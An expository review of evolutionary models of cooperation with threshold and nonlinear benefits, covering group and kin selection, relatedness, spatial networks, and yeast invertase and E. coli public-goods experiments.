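By this standard, individuals that each draw their own set of partners have a social environment but no groups, which supports Károlyi and Scheuring. But Wilson's original paper already included "continuous" trait groups, centred on individual plants or territorial animals. Under that broader definition, the new model still has groups.

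### Sparse populations

Károlyi and Scheuring also let population density vary. Individuals live at a fixed number of sites and die at a rate d. Offspring land on random sites and survive only if the site is empty. The population settles at a density of 1 − d, whatever the mix of strategies. An interaction group is a random set of sites, some of them empty. An empty site contributes nothing, so it has the same effect on the other members as a defector.

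The share of all sites that cooperators occupy therefore approaches the usual stable frequency, if there are enough individuals to reach it. In the boat example, the stable frequency is 80 per cent.

| Death rate d | Share of sites occupied | Cooperators among the living, starting above the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 80% to 20% | 100% |
| Above 0.8 | Below 20% | None |

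As the population thins, cooperators make up a growing share of it until no defectors remain. Cooperators vanish abruptly once the death rate passes a critical value, because even a population of cooperators is then too sparse to reach the threshold often enough. This collapse does not occur if one cooperator is enough to reach the threshold. Károlyi and Scheuring suggest testing these predictions with microbes in the laboratory. They propose that a rise in the production of a shared substance could be an early sign of its sudden loss.

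Random variation in group size has a similarly mixed effect. In simulations with an average of 12 members per group and a cost of 0.1, moderate variation increased the frequency of cooperators, but larger variation reduced it when some groups had too few members to reach the threshold.

In this model, cooperation doesn't affect population density, although a shared enzyme or a successful hunt would presumably support more individuals. In 2006 Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli added this feedback to the linear game. When defectors spread, the population shrinks and interaction groups get smaller, until the multiplier r exceeds the number of players and cooperators recover. Cooperators and defectors can then coexist even with linear benefits, but the whole population may die out if it starts with too few cooperators.

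### When competitors come from the same group

The result depends on rowers and passengers competing with members of other crews. Károlyi and Scheuring acknowledge that selection favours defectors if competitors come from the same group, citing Hilbe's *Local Replicator Dynamics* (2011). In Hilbe's model, groups form at random from an infinite population, each member plays a two-player game with every other member of the group, and one member may then copy another from the same group.

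Hilbe found that local copying can eliminate cooperators even when there is no dilemma. In one example, a cooperator earns 10 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 9 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. A player therefore earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But in a group of three cooperators and one defector, the defector averages 9 and the cooperators only 7, so group mates tend to copy the defector. Defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and a cooperating partner's by 9, and this spite succeeds because players compete with the partners they harm.

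Hilbe's analysis covers only two-player games, but the same reasoning applies to the boat. A rower always earns c less than a passenger in its own crew. If a fraction L of competitive encounters takes place between crew mates and the rest between strangers from different crews, the advantage of rowers becomes

(1 − L) · 2x(1 − x)b − c.

Local competition thus has the same effect on the equilibria as dividing the benefit among fewer successful encounters. With c/b = 0.32, a stable mixture exists only if L is below 0.36. Increasing L from 0 to 0.2 raises the barrier from 20 to 28 per cent and lowers the stable frequency from 80 to 72 per cent. At L = 1 only the within-group part of selection remains, and rowers die out unless they start at 100 per cent.

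Population geneticists similarly distinguish soft selection, in which every group contributes the same number of offspring, from hard selection, in which productive groups contribute more. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, used covariances to relate these forms of selection to one another. Rowers need hard selection, because a successful crew's extra offspring must be able to take places from other crews.

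Károlyi and Scheuring expect real populations to lie between the two extremes, since organisms that move little both interact and compete with their neighbours. Hilbe finds local comparison more plausible for human learning, because people can see how well their everyday partners do, and it is unclear why they would imitate a stranger from another group.

### Causes or bookkeeping?

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show that the individual and group descriptions are mathematically interchangeable. For a crew with two rowers, one can record either the offspring of each rower (1.68) and of the passenger (2), or the crew's total output (5.36) and the rowers' share of it (62.7 per cent). Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, and together with the frequencies of the different crews, both predict the same change. They recommend switching between the two views because each makes some facts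 easier to see.

Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober accept the mathematics but hold that only the multilevel description captures the causes. Frank regards group selection as one causal scheme among several, with some advantages and significant limitations. Counting rowers over the generations could not settle this disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same numbers.

Many kin selection theorists consider the two theories equivalent for another reason. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) re-examined a model by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak in which groups grow, split and replace one another, with occasional migration. Traulsen and Nowak had presented its result as group selection and challenged others to derive it from kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues derived the same condition under which helping spreads. Migration and splitting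 are so rare in the model that all members of a group descend from one recent ancestor, so their relatedness is one.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that kin selection and group selection are one process, but they define kin selection as operating when relatives interact, as they do whenever limited dispersal keeps them together. The boat's crews are formed at random, so relatedness is zero, yet the between-group part of selection is +0.0341 at the stable mixture. By these definitions, the boat has group selection without kin selection. Inclusive fitness theory still covers the case, with the rower's gain counted as a direct benefit.

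Both sides of this debate appeal to nonlinear benefits. Archetti and Scheuring complain that most theory has concentrated on pairs and linear public goods. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012) make much the same complaint in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, but they use it to defend group and kin selection.

By contrast, biologists can measure the scale of competition. Lehmann and colleagues point out that it also matters among relatives. In some models with limited dispersal and non-overlapping generations, competition between related neighbours completely cancels the benefit of helping. Competition between whole groups avoids this. In groups of relatives and strangers alike, a biologist has to find out where cooperators' offspring settle and whom they displace to predict how the cooperators will fare.

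## Whether cooperation can start without relatives, and in how large a group

In the boat example with c/b = 0.32, a new gene for rowing starts far below the 20 per cent barrier, so selection should soon remove it if strangers share the boat.

### Crossing the barrier with relatives

Early rowers would do better if they shared boats with relatives. Suppose that a fraction F of crews are clonal, so that all three members inherit the same strategy, while the other crews form at random. This is the constant assortment described earlier, so the advantage of rowers in units of b is again

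F + (1 − F) · 2x(1 − x) − c/b.

When rowers are very rare, a rower in a random crew almost never has a rowing partner, so only clonal crews reach the threshold. Rowing can then spread only if F exceeds c/b. If F is smaller, relatives lower the frequency that rowers must reach before rowing can spread, but not to zero.

| Share of clonal crews, F | Barrier and stable mixture at c/b = 0.32 | Barrier and stable mixture at c/b = 0.6 |
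|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | None, only passengers remain |
| 0.1 | 0.14 and 0.86 | None, only passengers remain |
| 0.25 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.37 and 0.63 |
| 0.4 | None, everyone rows | 0.21 and 0.79 |
| 0.65 | None, everyone rows | None, everyone rows |

At the higher cost, rowers can persist if F is above 0.2 but can start only if F is above 0.6. Between these values, the outcome depends on the population's history. With F = 0.4, one population may have 79 per cent rowers and another none under the same conditions. At the lower cost, rowers need relatives to start but not to persist.

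In this example F is also the relatedness between crew mates, but relatedness alone doesn't determine whether rowing can start. Suppose that some crews contain two clones and a stranger, and the rest form at random. Two rowers are enough to move the boat, so a rare rower gets the benefit whenever its clone is aboard. Two-thirds of the members of these mixed crews have a clone aboard, so rowing spreads from rarity if more than 48 per cent of crews are of this kind. At that threshold, the average relatedness between crew mates is only 0.16, half the threshold for crews of three clones, because a third clone adds nothing. If the boat needed three rowers, pairs of clones could never start cooperation, however common they were.

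In *Group selection*, van Veelen argues that relatedness can be the wrong measure when groups have more than two members. One also has to know how often three, four or more members share an ancestor.

### From kin to strangers

*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) proposes that human cooperation began among relatives and persisted when people started working with strangers. Bach and colleagues had already made this argument in words, and simulations supported it. The paper adds a model that tracks family groups of every size, using a method Ohtsuki developed in 2014.

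Their population is infinitely large, and its members play a threshold game that needs more than one contributor but fewer than all. Offspring compete across the whole population, not just with their neighbours. The model measures the tendency to group with kin by the homophily h, the average share of recruits who are relatives of someone already in the group. Groups form one member at a time, in one of three ways:

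- A randomly chosen leader recruits everyone else, and each recruit is the leader's relative with probability h. Foraging bands of the Nambikwara people of Brazil inspired this version.
- A random current member recruits the next one, who is that member's relative with probability h.
- Each member attracts its own relatives, while the group as a whole attracts strangers with a fixed strength. Strangers therefore make up a falling share of new arrivals as the group grows.

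The first way favours cooperation most, because strangers the leader recruits don't bring their own families. If every member can recruit, a stranger may bring in relatives who also defect. The largest family's share of the group then shrinks as groups get bigger, so this version favours cooperation least. In the other two versions, that share settles at a constant value.

If random groups cannot sustain cooperators, h has three critical values. Only defectors can survive until h passes the lowest, above which a barrier and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors appear. At another, the stable mixture reaches full cooperation, and rare defectors can no longer invade. At the remaining one, the barrier falls to zero and rare cooperators can invade. Either of these last two can come first as h rises, and in the boat with clonal crews they coincide at F = c/b.

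One example is a hunt by groups of eight that succeeds if at least five take part. Everyone in a successful group gains 3, and each hunter gives up 1, so c/b is 1/3. A hunter among strangers is pivotal at most 29 per cent of the time, which is less than 1/3, so random groups cannot sustain hunting. When hunters are rare, a hunt succeeds only if all five come from the same family. If a leader recruits the group, this happens often enough for hunting to spread when h is above about 0.49. Once hunting is common, it survives at somewhat lower values of h, but it collapses before h reaches zero.

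In their second example, four hunters are enough for a hunt to succeed, and each hunter loses only 0.5 if it fails. Hunting can then start in leader-led groups if h is above about 0.30. In random groups, hunting can persist with hunters making up about 47 per cent of the population, if they start above about 30 per cent. A population could therefore start hunting among kin and continue after all hunting partners had become strangers. Kristensen and colleagues found the same pattern with S-shaped benefits. When they made the curve flatter, cooperators could no longer persist in random groups, although kin still helped them start.

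The archaeological evidence for this history is indirect. Before about 1.6 million years ago, early humans moved materials about 13 kilometres, a distance comparable to a chimpanzee's home range. After about 130,000 years ago, they moved them hundreds of kilometres. This suggests wider contacts, but it doesn't show who hunted together or whether cooperative hunting had already spread among relatives. Kristensen and colleagues also cite evidence that the returns from hunting follow a roughly S-shaped curve as the number of hunters increases.

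Kristensen and colleagues also draw evidence from laboratory games. Players in linear public goods games often contribute more when others do, although the return on a contribution doesn't depend on what others give. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that people apply habits from nonlinear situations, where the return does depend on others' contributions. In one study, the players who matched others' contributions tended to believe that the most profitable strategy depended on what others did. In chat logs from another study, players mistook the linear game for a coordination problem.

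These studies are fairly good evidence that people misread the game, but weak evidence about where the habit came from. People could also learn to match contributions through repeated dealings with the same partners, and Kristensen and colleagues accept that repetition has a strong effect in group games. They also note that their model predicts the mix of cooperative and uncooperative people seen in experiments. But many other models predict this too, and the differences between players may be learned rather than inherited.

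A rival explanation of cooperation with strangers is that early humans helped everyone nearby, who were usually relatives, and their descendants kept doing so once their neighbors were strangers. On this account, helping strangers is a mistake that lowers the helper's fitness, so selection should gradually remove it. In the model of Kristensen and colleagues, by contrast, selection maintains cooperation among strangers if a pivotal contribution is valuable enough. Measuring whether people who stop contributing to real group projects are better or worse off would help distinguish the two explanations.

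### Starting among strangers

Kristensen and colleagues conclude that their explanation needs both past homophily and nonlinear benefits. This is correct for the games they study, but cooperation can start without homophily in the volunteer's dilemma, or when an S-shaped benefit rises early enough that the first contributor is better off contributing.

In a group of three with c/b = 0.32 and Archetti and Scheuring's logistic benefit curve (steepness s = 2), whether cooperation can start depends on the curve's midpoint, which h now denotes. At h = 1.5, the first contributor adds only 24 per cent of the total benefit, which is less than the cost, so cooperators cannot spread when rare. At h = 1, the first contributor adds 44 per cent, and cooperators spread from rarity and settle at 61 per cent of the population. The benefit of the first contribution therefore matters more for the origin of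 cooperation than whether the whole curve is S-shaped.

Small groups can also help cooperation start if the members divide a fixed benefit. A lone contributor that produces a total benefit b keeps b/2 in a pair and b/3 in a group of three, so b must be at least twice the cost of contributing in pairs and three times the cost in threes. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* analyses populations that play in both, and shows that if half the games are of each kind, b must be at least 2.4 times the cost. Because of the pairs, rare cooperators can begin to spread even if they would lose in a population that played only in threes.

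When there is a barrier, cooperators may cross it by chance in a small population. Without selection, the descendants of a single rower would reach 20 per cent of a population of N individuals with probability 5/N, which is one in ten for 50 individuals and one in a thousand for 5,000. Selection against rare rowers lowers these odds.

Theorists often ask instead whether a single mutant's descendants are more likely to take over a population of N individuals than they would be without selection, when this fixation probability is 1/N. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for exceeding 1/N in three-player games when selection is weak. In a large well-mixed population, the net gains from cooperating when zero, one and two partners cooperate, weighted by 3, 2 and 1, must add up to more than zero.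 The gain with no cooperating partner has the largest weight because every new mutation starts out rare.

For the boat at c/b = 0.32, the sum is 3 × (−0.32) + 2 × 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.08. Because this is positive, selection slightly favours a single rower's descendants taking over the population, despite the barrier. But the probability of a takeover is only a little above 1/N, so in a population of a million, about a million such mutations would have to arise before one could be expected to succeed. If selection is strong enough to outweigh chance, a takeover is much less likely.

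### The highest cost that large groups can bear

Cooperators can persist in random groups only if c/b is below the highest chance of being pivotal, and this chance falls as groups grow. In the table below, about half of each group must contribute. The last column gives the limit, 1/n, for a linear benefit with the same total.

| Group size n | Threshold k | Highest c/b with the threshold | Highest c/b with a linear benefit |
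|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

The number of cooperating partners varies around its average with a standard deviation of √[(n − 1)x(1 − x)]. In a group with 100 times as many partners, this number is spread over about ten times as many likely values, so it is about a tenth as likely to be the k − 1 that makes a contribution pivotal. At the most favourable frequency, m = (k − 1)/(n − 1), the chance of being pivotal is approximately

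1/√[2πm(1 − m)(n − 1)],

or about 0.8/√(n − 1) if half the group must contribute. The linear limit falls faster, in proportion to 1/n. A threshold thus gives large groups a growing advantage over a linear benefit, although the cost they can bear still becomes very small.

A large threshold also makes cooperation harder to start. If c/b is 0.01, the barrier in the three-player boat is about 0.5 per cent cooperators. With 100 players and a threshold of 50, it is about 39 per cent, because a contribution rarely matters unless the average number of cooperators is fairly close to the threshold.

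This difficulty comes more from the number of contributors required than from the number of beneficiaries. If two contributors are enough for a group of 100, the highest sustainable c/b is about 0.37. With c/b = 0.32, the barrier is at about 0.6 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture at 1.6 per cent. At that mixture, only about half the groups get the benefit, because the rest contain one cooperator or none.

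For microbes, group size depends on density. Cornforth, Sumpter and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy and group size in microbial cooperation*, take a group to be the N cells within reach of a secreted molecule. Each cell invests an amount between 0 and 1, and the cells share the resulting benefit B equally. The population evolves by small changes in investment. Starting from a population in which every cell invests x, a slightly higher investment pays if

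B′(Nx)/N > C′(x),

where B′ is the extra benefit from a little more total investment and C′ is the extra cost to the cell.

If B is S-shaped, small groups contribute too little in total to reach the steep part of the curve, while in very large groups each cell gets back too small a share of what it adds. Cooperation can therefore persist only at intermediate group sizes. Cornforth and colleagues show that raising the density of a sparse population can make cooperation possible, whereas earlier models, whose benefit curves had no steepening part, had concluded that higher density always works against secreted public goods.

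In one example, groups have 30 cells and each further unit of investment costs a little less than the one before. If cells start by investing less than about 0.2, their investment falls to zero. If they start higher, it evolves to about 0.4, and the population then splits into cells that invest fully and cells that invest nothing. The two types coexist, with producers at about 45 per cent, if producers start at more than about 18 per cent. The model therefore produces the two types that threshold games usually assume.

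Cornforth and colleagues call the region below the barrier an evolutionary trap. Many bacteria spend long periods at low density, where production can decline so far that it doesn't recover when density rises. Quorum sensing, in which cells detect how many others are nearby through the signalling molecules they release, can prevent this loss. In simulations with groups of 5 or 45 cells, constant production always disappeared, but production could persist if cells produced only in large groups. But quorum sensing did little to help production start. When production was very low, cells evolved to require larger groups before producing, which made production harder to establish.

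Relatives can remove the upper limit on group size. If the cost is proportional to investment and groups of N₀ strangers can sustain some production, any larger group can sustain it too when the relatedness between partners exceeds 1/N₀. For example, if ten strangers can sustain production, so can thousands of cells with a relatedness just above 0.1. A producer among ten strangers gets back a tenth of the benefit it adds. In a very large group its own share is negligible, but at this relatedness more than a tenth of the benefit goes to copies of its genes.

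### Small mutations and competition between relatives

Whether relatives can remove the barrier also depends on how much a single mutation changes behaviour. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, study individuals that inherit a probability of cooperating, which mutations change only slightly. They show that a game between relatives has the same evolutionary dynamics as a game between strangers in which each player receives its own payoff plus κ times the payoffs of its partners. Here κ is a measure of relatedness that allows for local competition.

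In the boat, this multiplies the average benefit from one's own contribution by 1 + 2κ. If everyone rows with probability x, selection favours a slightly higher probability when

(1 + 2κ) · 2x(1 − x) > c/b.

The left side approaches zero as x does, so there is always a barrier. Even with κ = 1, the value for clonal crews without local competition, the barrier is at about 6 per cent. If three clones each row 1 per cent of the time, two of them almost never row together, but each still loses fitness from its wasted attempts. A mutation that made all three row every time would succeed immediately. Kristensen and colleagues note the same difference between their model, in which a mutant switches fully to cooperating, and a 2015 model by Peña and coauthors, which assumes small changes.

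Cornforth and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for secreted molecules. In large groups of relatives, the barrier comes close to zero but does not vanish. They suggest that a large mutation, or a gene acquired from other bacteria, could carry a population over the remaining barrier.

κ can be zero even when neighbours are relatives. Suppose that a population consists of many groups of three, a tenth of the offspring migrate, and half the adults survive to the next generation. The formula that Peña and colleagues give for such populations yields κ = 0.13. The boat's barrier is then at 15 per cent and its stable state at 85 per cent. If no adults survive, κ is zero and the population has the same equilibria as a population of strangers, because competition between relatives exactly cancels the advantage of helping them. Stronger local competition makes κ negative, and below −0.18 the stable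 mixture disappears.

Archetti and colleagues cited Matessi and Karlin (1984) for the possibility that relatedness doesn't always help when benefits are nonlinear. In the model of Peña and colleagues, a positive κ always helps contributors to a good that everyone shares, as long as further contributions never reduce its benefit. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* lists Matessi and Karlin among those who define costs and benefits by what would have happened had an individual acted differently. Hamilton's rule can fail under that definition, but this doesn't imply that relatives make cooperation harder.

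Relatedness can also create a barrier to rare helpers in cases where strangers would never cooperate. If helpers die and only non-helpers benefit, as in self-destructive *Salmonella*, helping cannot evolve among strangers. Among relatives, selection can favour helping, but with increasing returns it can do so only at intermediate frequencies, because rare helpers may achieve little and, when helpers are common, few survivors are left to benefit. Peña and colleagues read the *Salmonella* data as showing increasing returns, whereas Archetti and Scheuring saw diminishing returns in the same study.

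### Neighbours on grids and networks

Limited movement brings relatives together, but it also makes them compete. Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, simulated 90,000 individuals on a grid, each playing a nine-person threshold game with its eight nearest neighbours. Neighbours competed to replace one another. Offspring stayed next to their parents, so cooperators formed clusters.

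Movement broke up these clusters and reduced cooperation. With a threshold of four and costs above 0.15b, cooperators always disappeared once there were more than about 0.3 swaps of neighbouring individuals per competitive encounter. This is compatible with the earlier result that random groups can sustain cooperators, because competitors on this grid are always neighbours and take part in each other's games. When individuals are well mixed, this arrangement amounts to the fully local competition in which defectors also win in the boat example.

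In a 2013 study by Vásárhelyi and Scheuring, the barrier practically disappeared in finite spatial populations. A few cooperators who happen to be neighbours can reach the threshold locally even if cooperators are rare overall. Cooperation can therefore start without kin recognition, but it still depends on assortment, since neighbours on such a grid tend to share ancestors. The main simulations by Czárán and Scheuring tested whether cooperation persists rather than whether it can start, as they began with 50 per cent cooperators, or 80 per cent when the threshold was seven.

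At high thresholds and low costs, cooperators could take over the whole grid. Defectors at the centre of a large patch get no benefit, so their patches stay small and can die out by chance. This outcome depends on mutation never reintroducing defectors. With a threshold of four, weak selection favoured cooperators when the cost of cooperating was low, but strong selection favoured them when it was high. Stronger selection broke large patches into smaller ones, which helped whichever type was rarer.

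*Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2013) places the game with diminishing or increasing returns on a network where each individual has the same number of neighbours. Each individual organises a game with all its neighbours and joins the games they organise. With linear benefits, having few neighbours helps cooperation. If each individual has four, a contribution must give the group of five about 3.6 times what it costs the contributor, compared with five times in a well-mixed population.

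If each contribution adds slightly more than the one before, cooperation is hardest with a moderate number of neighbours. Li and colleagues conclude that synergy works "with strangers but not with neighbors". In their model, however, having more neighbours also means larger groups. If each contribution adds 5 per cent more than the previous one, the hundredth adds about 125 times as much as the first. Much of the advantage of having many neighbours may therefore come from returns that grow without limit, which are unlikely in biology.

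Sheng and colleagues separate the two effects by keeping the group size fixed while varying how many groups each individual belongs to. When an individual dies, a neighbour's offspring takes its place, so cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. For the three-player boat, their condition gives the following limits on the cost at which selection favours a single cooperator's descendants taking over the population.

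| Groups per individual | Highest c/b, threshold of two | Highest c/b, linear benefit with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Very many | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In this model, belonging to fewer groups helps cooperators under both kinds of benefit, and slightly more under the threshold kind. Sheng and colleagues also find that cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost in groups of three than in pairs in the public goods games they compare, where the members divide the benefit.

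In these networks everyone belongs to the same number of groups, but in many real networks a few individuals belong to far more groups than the rest. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* finds that such unequal networks promote cooperation, but that the outcome depends strongly on where the first cooperators are placed.

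## Experiments with yeast, bacteria and tumour cells

An experimenter can test whether unrelated cells can sustain cooperation by mixing cells that make a shared substance with cells that don't, and keeping relatives from staying together. If each type increases when it is rare, the two will coexist. To connect this outcome with the nonlinear model, the experimenter must also measure how much making the substance reduces a cell's growth, and how growth changes with the number of producers. In their 2020 preprint, Archetti and colleagues list nine studies of cell populations as evidence for the model, but few meet all these conditions.

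### Yeast in a shaken flask

The clearest case is invertase, the enzyme yeast use to digest sucrose. In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew ordinary baker's yeast together with a strain whose invertase gene they had deleted. Invertase works just outside the cell membrane, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures about 1 per cent of the glucose and fructose it makes, while the rest diffuses away.

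Gore and colleagues kept the cultures well mixed. Non-producers spread when they were rare. Over a wide range of conditions, producers also spread when they were rare, so the two strains coexisted stably.

Gore and colleagues could also change the cost of cooperating. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains that the producers could not make the amino acid histidine, so giving them less of it slowed their growth. To find the benefit curve, Gore and colleagues measured growth at different glucose concentrations. Growth rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so additional glucose brought diminishing returns.

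This experiment comes closest to ruling out assortment. The flask contained no separate groups, mixing broke up families, and each strain increased when rare. Yeast in the wild may grow in clumps or colonies, so they may persist for a different reason.

### Does the private share explain coexistence?

Researchers disagree about the 1 per cent that a producer keeps. In 2014 Kirill Korolev, João Xavier and Gore published an article that applied lessons from microbial populations to cancer (Paiste, 2014, *Yeast studies suggest alternative cancer approach*). Archetti and colleagues criticise their article for claiming that such private benefits alone stabilise public goods. They regard a private benefit as merely a lower cost.

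The model that Gore and colleagues fitted to their yeast in 2009 helps to settle this. Let x be the share of producers in the flask and ε the share of the sugar that a producer keeps. Growth depends on the available sugar raised to a power α, which they estimated at about 0.15. The two types then grow at the following rates:

- a producer grows at [ε + (1 − ε)x]^α − c;
- a non-producer grows at [(1 − ε)x]^α.

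Here c is the growth a cell loses by making invertase, relative to the growth it gets from sugar when every cell is a producer. With α = 1 the benefit is linear, and the difference between the two rates is ε − c for any share of producers.

| Benefit of sugar | Share the producer keeps | Outcome in a well-mixed flask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 per cent | Only producers if c is below 0.01, none if it is above |
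| Levels off (α = 0.15) | None | No producers at any cost |
| Levels off (α = 0.15) | 1 per cent | Coexistence if c is between about 0.0015 and 0.50 |

Coexistence requires both the private share and a nonlinear benefit. If producers kept no private share, both types would always get the same amount of sugar, and producers would be worse off by c. If the benefit were linear, the private share would be worth the same at every frequency, so one type would take over.

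Archetti and colleagues are therefore right that a private share can't by itself produce a stable mixture. But the share doesn't simply reduce the cost by a fixed amount, because the curve makes it worth more when producers are rare. In a culture with almost no producers, the 1 per cent is nearly all the sugar a producer gets, and it is worth about 0.50. In a culture of producers, where sugar is plentiful, it is worth only 0.0015.

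This also explains how the model of random groups can apply to a flask with millions of cells. If all the cells shared the sugar equally, one more producer would increase its own supply by less than a millionth, far too little to offset any realistic cost. In a group of 100 that shares equally, a producer supplies itself with a hundredth of what the group could make. A cell in the flask that keeps 1 per cent of the sugar it makes benefits by about as much. In *Finite size effects in diffusive public goods games*, Gerlee and Altrock derive a similar effect for substances that diffuse away from the cell. They find that a correction proportional to cell size describes how producers fare in a random mixture and can account for cooperation where one would expect a tragedy of the commons.

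The private share can evolve. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), yeast that made invertase evolved alongside non-producers in sucrose, and the producers' fitness increased. The evolved producers had extra copies of genes for sugar transporters, which suggests they took up more of the sugar before it escaped. In the model above, with c = 0.02, raising the private share from 1 to 2 per cent increases the stable frequency of producers from about 4 to 10 per cent.

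Yeast producers receive slightly more of the public good than non-producers do, and when producers are rare this is enough for them to outgrow the non-producers in the same flask. Wilson's argument that a public good can't give its producers an advantage within their own group assumes instead that both receive the same amount.

### Which game do yeast play?

In 2004, Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano, who developed an earlier version of this yeast system, described invertase production as a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better choice whatever others do. Gore and colleagues called it a snowdrift game. In the two-player version, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel alone if necessary. The rarer strategy does better, as in the yeast cultures.

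Both descriptions can be right. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* reports that yeast can play either game, or one in which producers always win, depending on the cost of invertase and the share of sugar that producers capture. In the model with α = 0.15 and producers capturing 1 per cent of the sugar, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the cost is above 0.50, a snowdrift game if it is between 0.0015 and 0.50, and one that producers always win if it is lower.

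However, each yeast cell's growth depends on the sugar that all the cells around it release, so a many-player public goods game describes the interaction better than a two-player game. The two-player game still predicts the main observed outcome, coexistence, which is also consistent with the many-player game.

Archetti and colleagues complain that, with two exceptions, the researchers behind such results didn't interpret them as nonlinear public goods. This is unfair to Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden, who used the word "snowdrift" but also had a model with nonlinear benefits. *Games microbes play*, the abstract of a 2010 talk about their work, uses that model to explain coexistence.

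The yeast results don't test every part of the threshold model. Invertase brings diminishing returns, so producers can increase from very low numbers and face no barrier like the one in the boat. A barrier did appear in a 2013 study in which Alvaro Sanchez and Gore let the population size vary. Depending on the starting mixture, the yeast either reached stable coexistence or collapsed because too few cells were producing invertase.

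Real yeast also differ from the model's fixed cooperators, because glucose suppresses invertase production. According to the 2010 abstract, ordinary yeast cells cooperate only when they compete with cheats. In the same experiments, spatial structure always helped producers, whereas Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 model predicted that it would often harm them in a snowdrift game.

Clumping can determine whether yeast grow. *Sticking Together Helps Cells Capture More Food* (Robinson, 2011) describes work by John Koschwanez, Kevin Foster and Andrew Murray in which clumps of cells grew under conditions where single cells could not. A lone cell captured too little of its own glucose, while cells in a clump also captured glucose from their neighbours. Clumping also seemed to protect producers from cheats. When a clump forms because dividing cells fail to separate, the neighbours are clones. Unrelated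 cells can therefore sustain production of the same enzyme in a shaken, sugar-rich flask, but production can depend on relatives when food is scarce.

### More cells with fewer producers

The nonlinear model also predicts that a population may do best with some defectors, because extra contributions are wasted. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) appear to confirm this in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. On sucrose agar plates, mixtures of producers and non-producers reached higher final cell numbers than producers alone.

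They measured both the cost and the benefit of invertase. In a medium with glucose but no sucrose, producers made the enzyme but had no use for it, and non-producers had a 4 per cent fitness advantage. On sucrose, a pure culture of producers doubled 0.56 times per hour and a pure culture of non-producers 0.46 times. Non-producers could still grow because yeast can also take up sucrose whole and digest it inside the cell, though less efficiently. These figures come from different media, so their ratio isn't the cost-benefit ratio of any particular culture.

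MacLean and colleagues explain the peak by three inefficiencies:

- Yeast use glucose less efficiently when there is a lot of it. Many producers together cause a short, high burst of glucose, while a culture with some non-producers releases it more slowly.
- Producers respond to glucose, not sucrose, and go on making invertase after the sucrose has run out.
- On agar, cells don't share the sugar equally, so some are exposed to much more of the burst than others.

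In their simulations, removing any one of these eliminated the peak. They tested two of the predictions. With very little sucrose, where the loss of efficiency should almost disappear, final numbers were highest when all the cells were producers. In well-shaken flasks, mixtures of producers and non-producers had no measurable advantage.

Because of the second result, this only weakly supports the theory of Archetti and colleagues, which concerns well-mixed populations. Wasted contributions would probably not be enough to explain the peak, either. In the model that Gore and colleagues used, average growth peaks below full production only if the cost exceeds about 0.15, and MacLean and colleagues measured a cost of roughly 0.04. Archetti and colleagues also describe the result as maximum growth, but the experiment measured the number of cells after the sugar ran out, not their growth rate.

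The experiment is better evidence for coexistence. The rarer producers were at the start, the better they did relative to non-producers. MacLean and colleagues used cultures that started with 20 to 80 per cent producers to estimate that the two types would be in balance at about 38 per cent producers in mixed populations. When they put each strain in separate spots on the plate, the estimate was 46 per cent. Assortment therefore raised the proportion of producers, but the two types would have coexisted without it.

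These equilibria are extrapolated from single rounds of growth. In The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, Gore warned that one still has to ask what such a population will evolve into. The estimated equilibria also differed from the mixtures that would produce the most cells, so natural selection would not be expected to make the population as productive as possible.

### Bacteria in randomly founded groups

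In 2009 John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler created a public good in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They engineered producers to release a signalling molecule that switched on antibiotic resistance in both producers and non-producers. The result was an example of Simpson's paradox, like the boat example. Producers grew more slowly than non-producers in every mixed culture, but cultures with many producers grew so much more in the presence of the antibiotic that the proportion of producers across all the cultures could rise.

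The groups must differ in composition for this to work. Chuang and colleagues first created the differences deliberately, then showed that they could arise by chance if each group started from only a few cells. Archetti and colleagues cite Chuang and colleagues' 2010 paper for a version in which repeated random subdivision kept both types in the population. Growth rose along an S-shaped curve as the proportion of producers increased.

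Unlike the yeast, these producers never did better than non-producers in the same culture. They would therefore have died out in a single well-mixed flask. They persisted because productive groups contributed more cells to the next round, which is the between-group selection that Wilson described.

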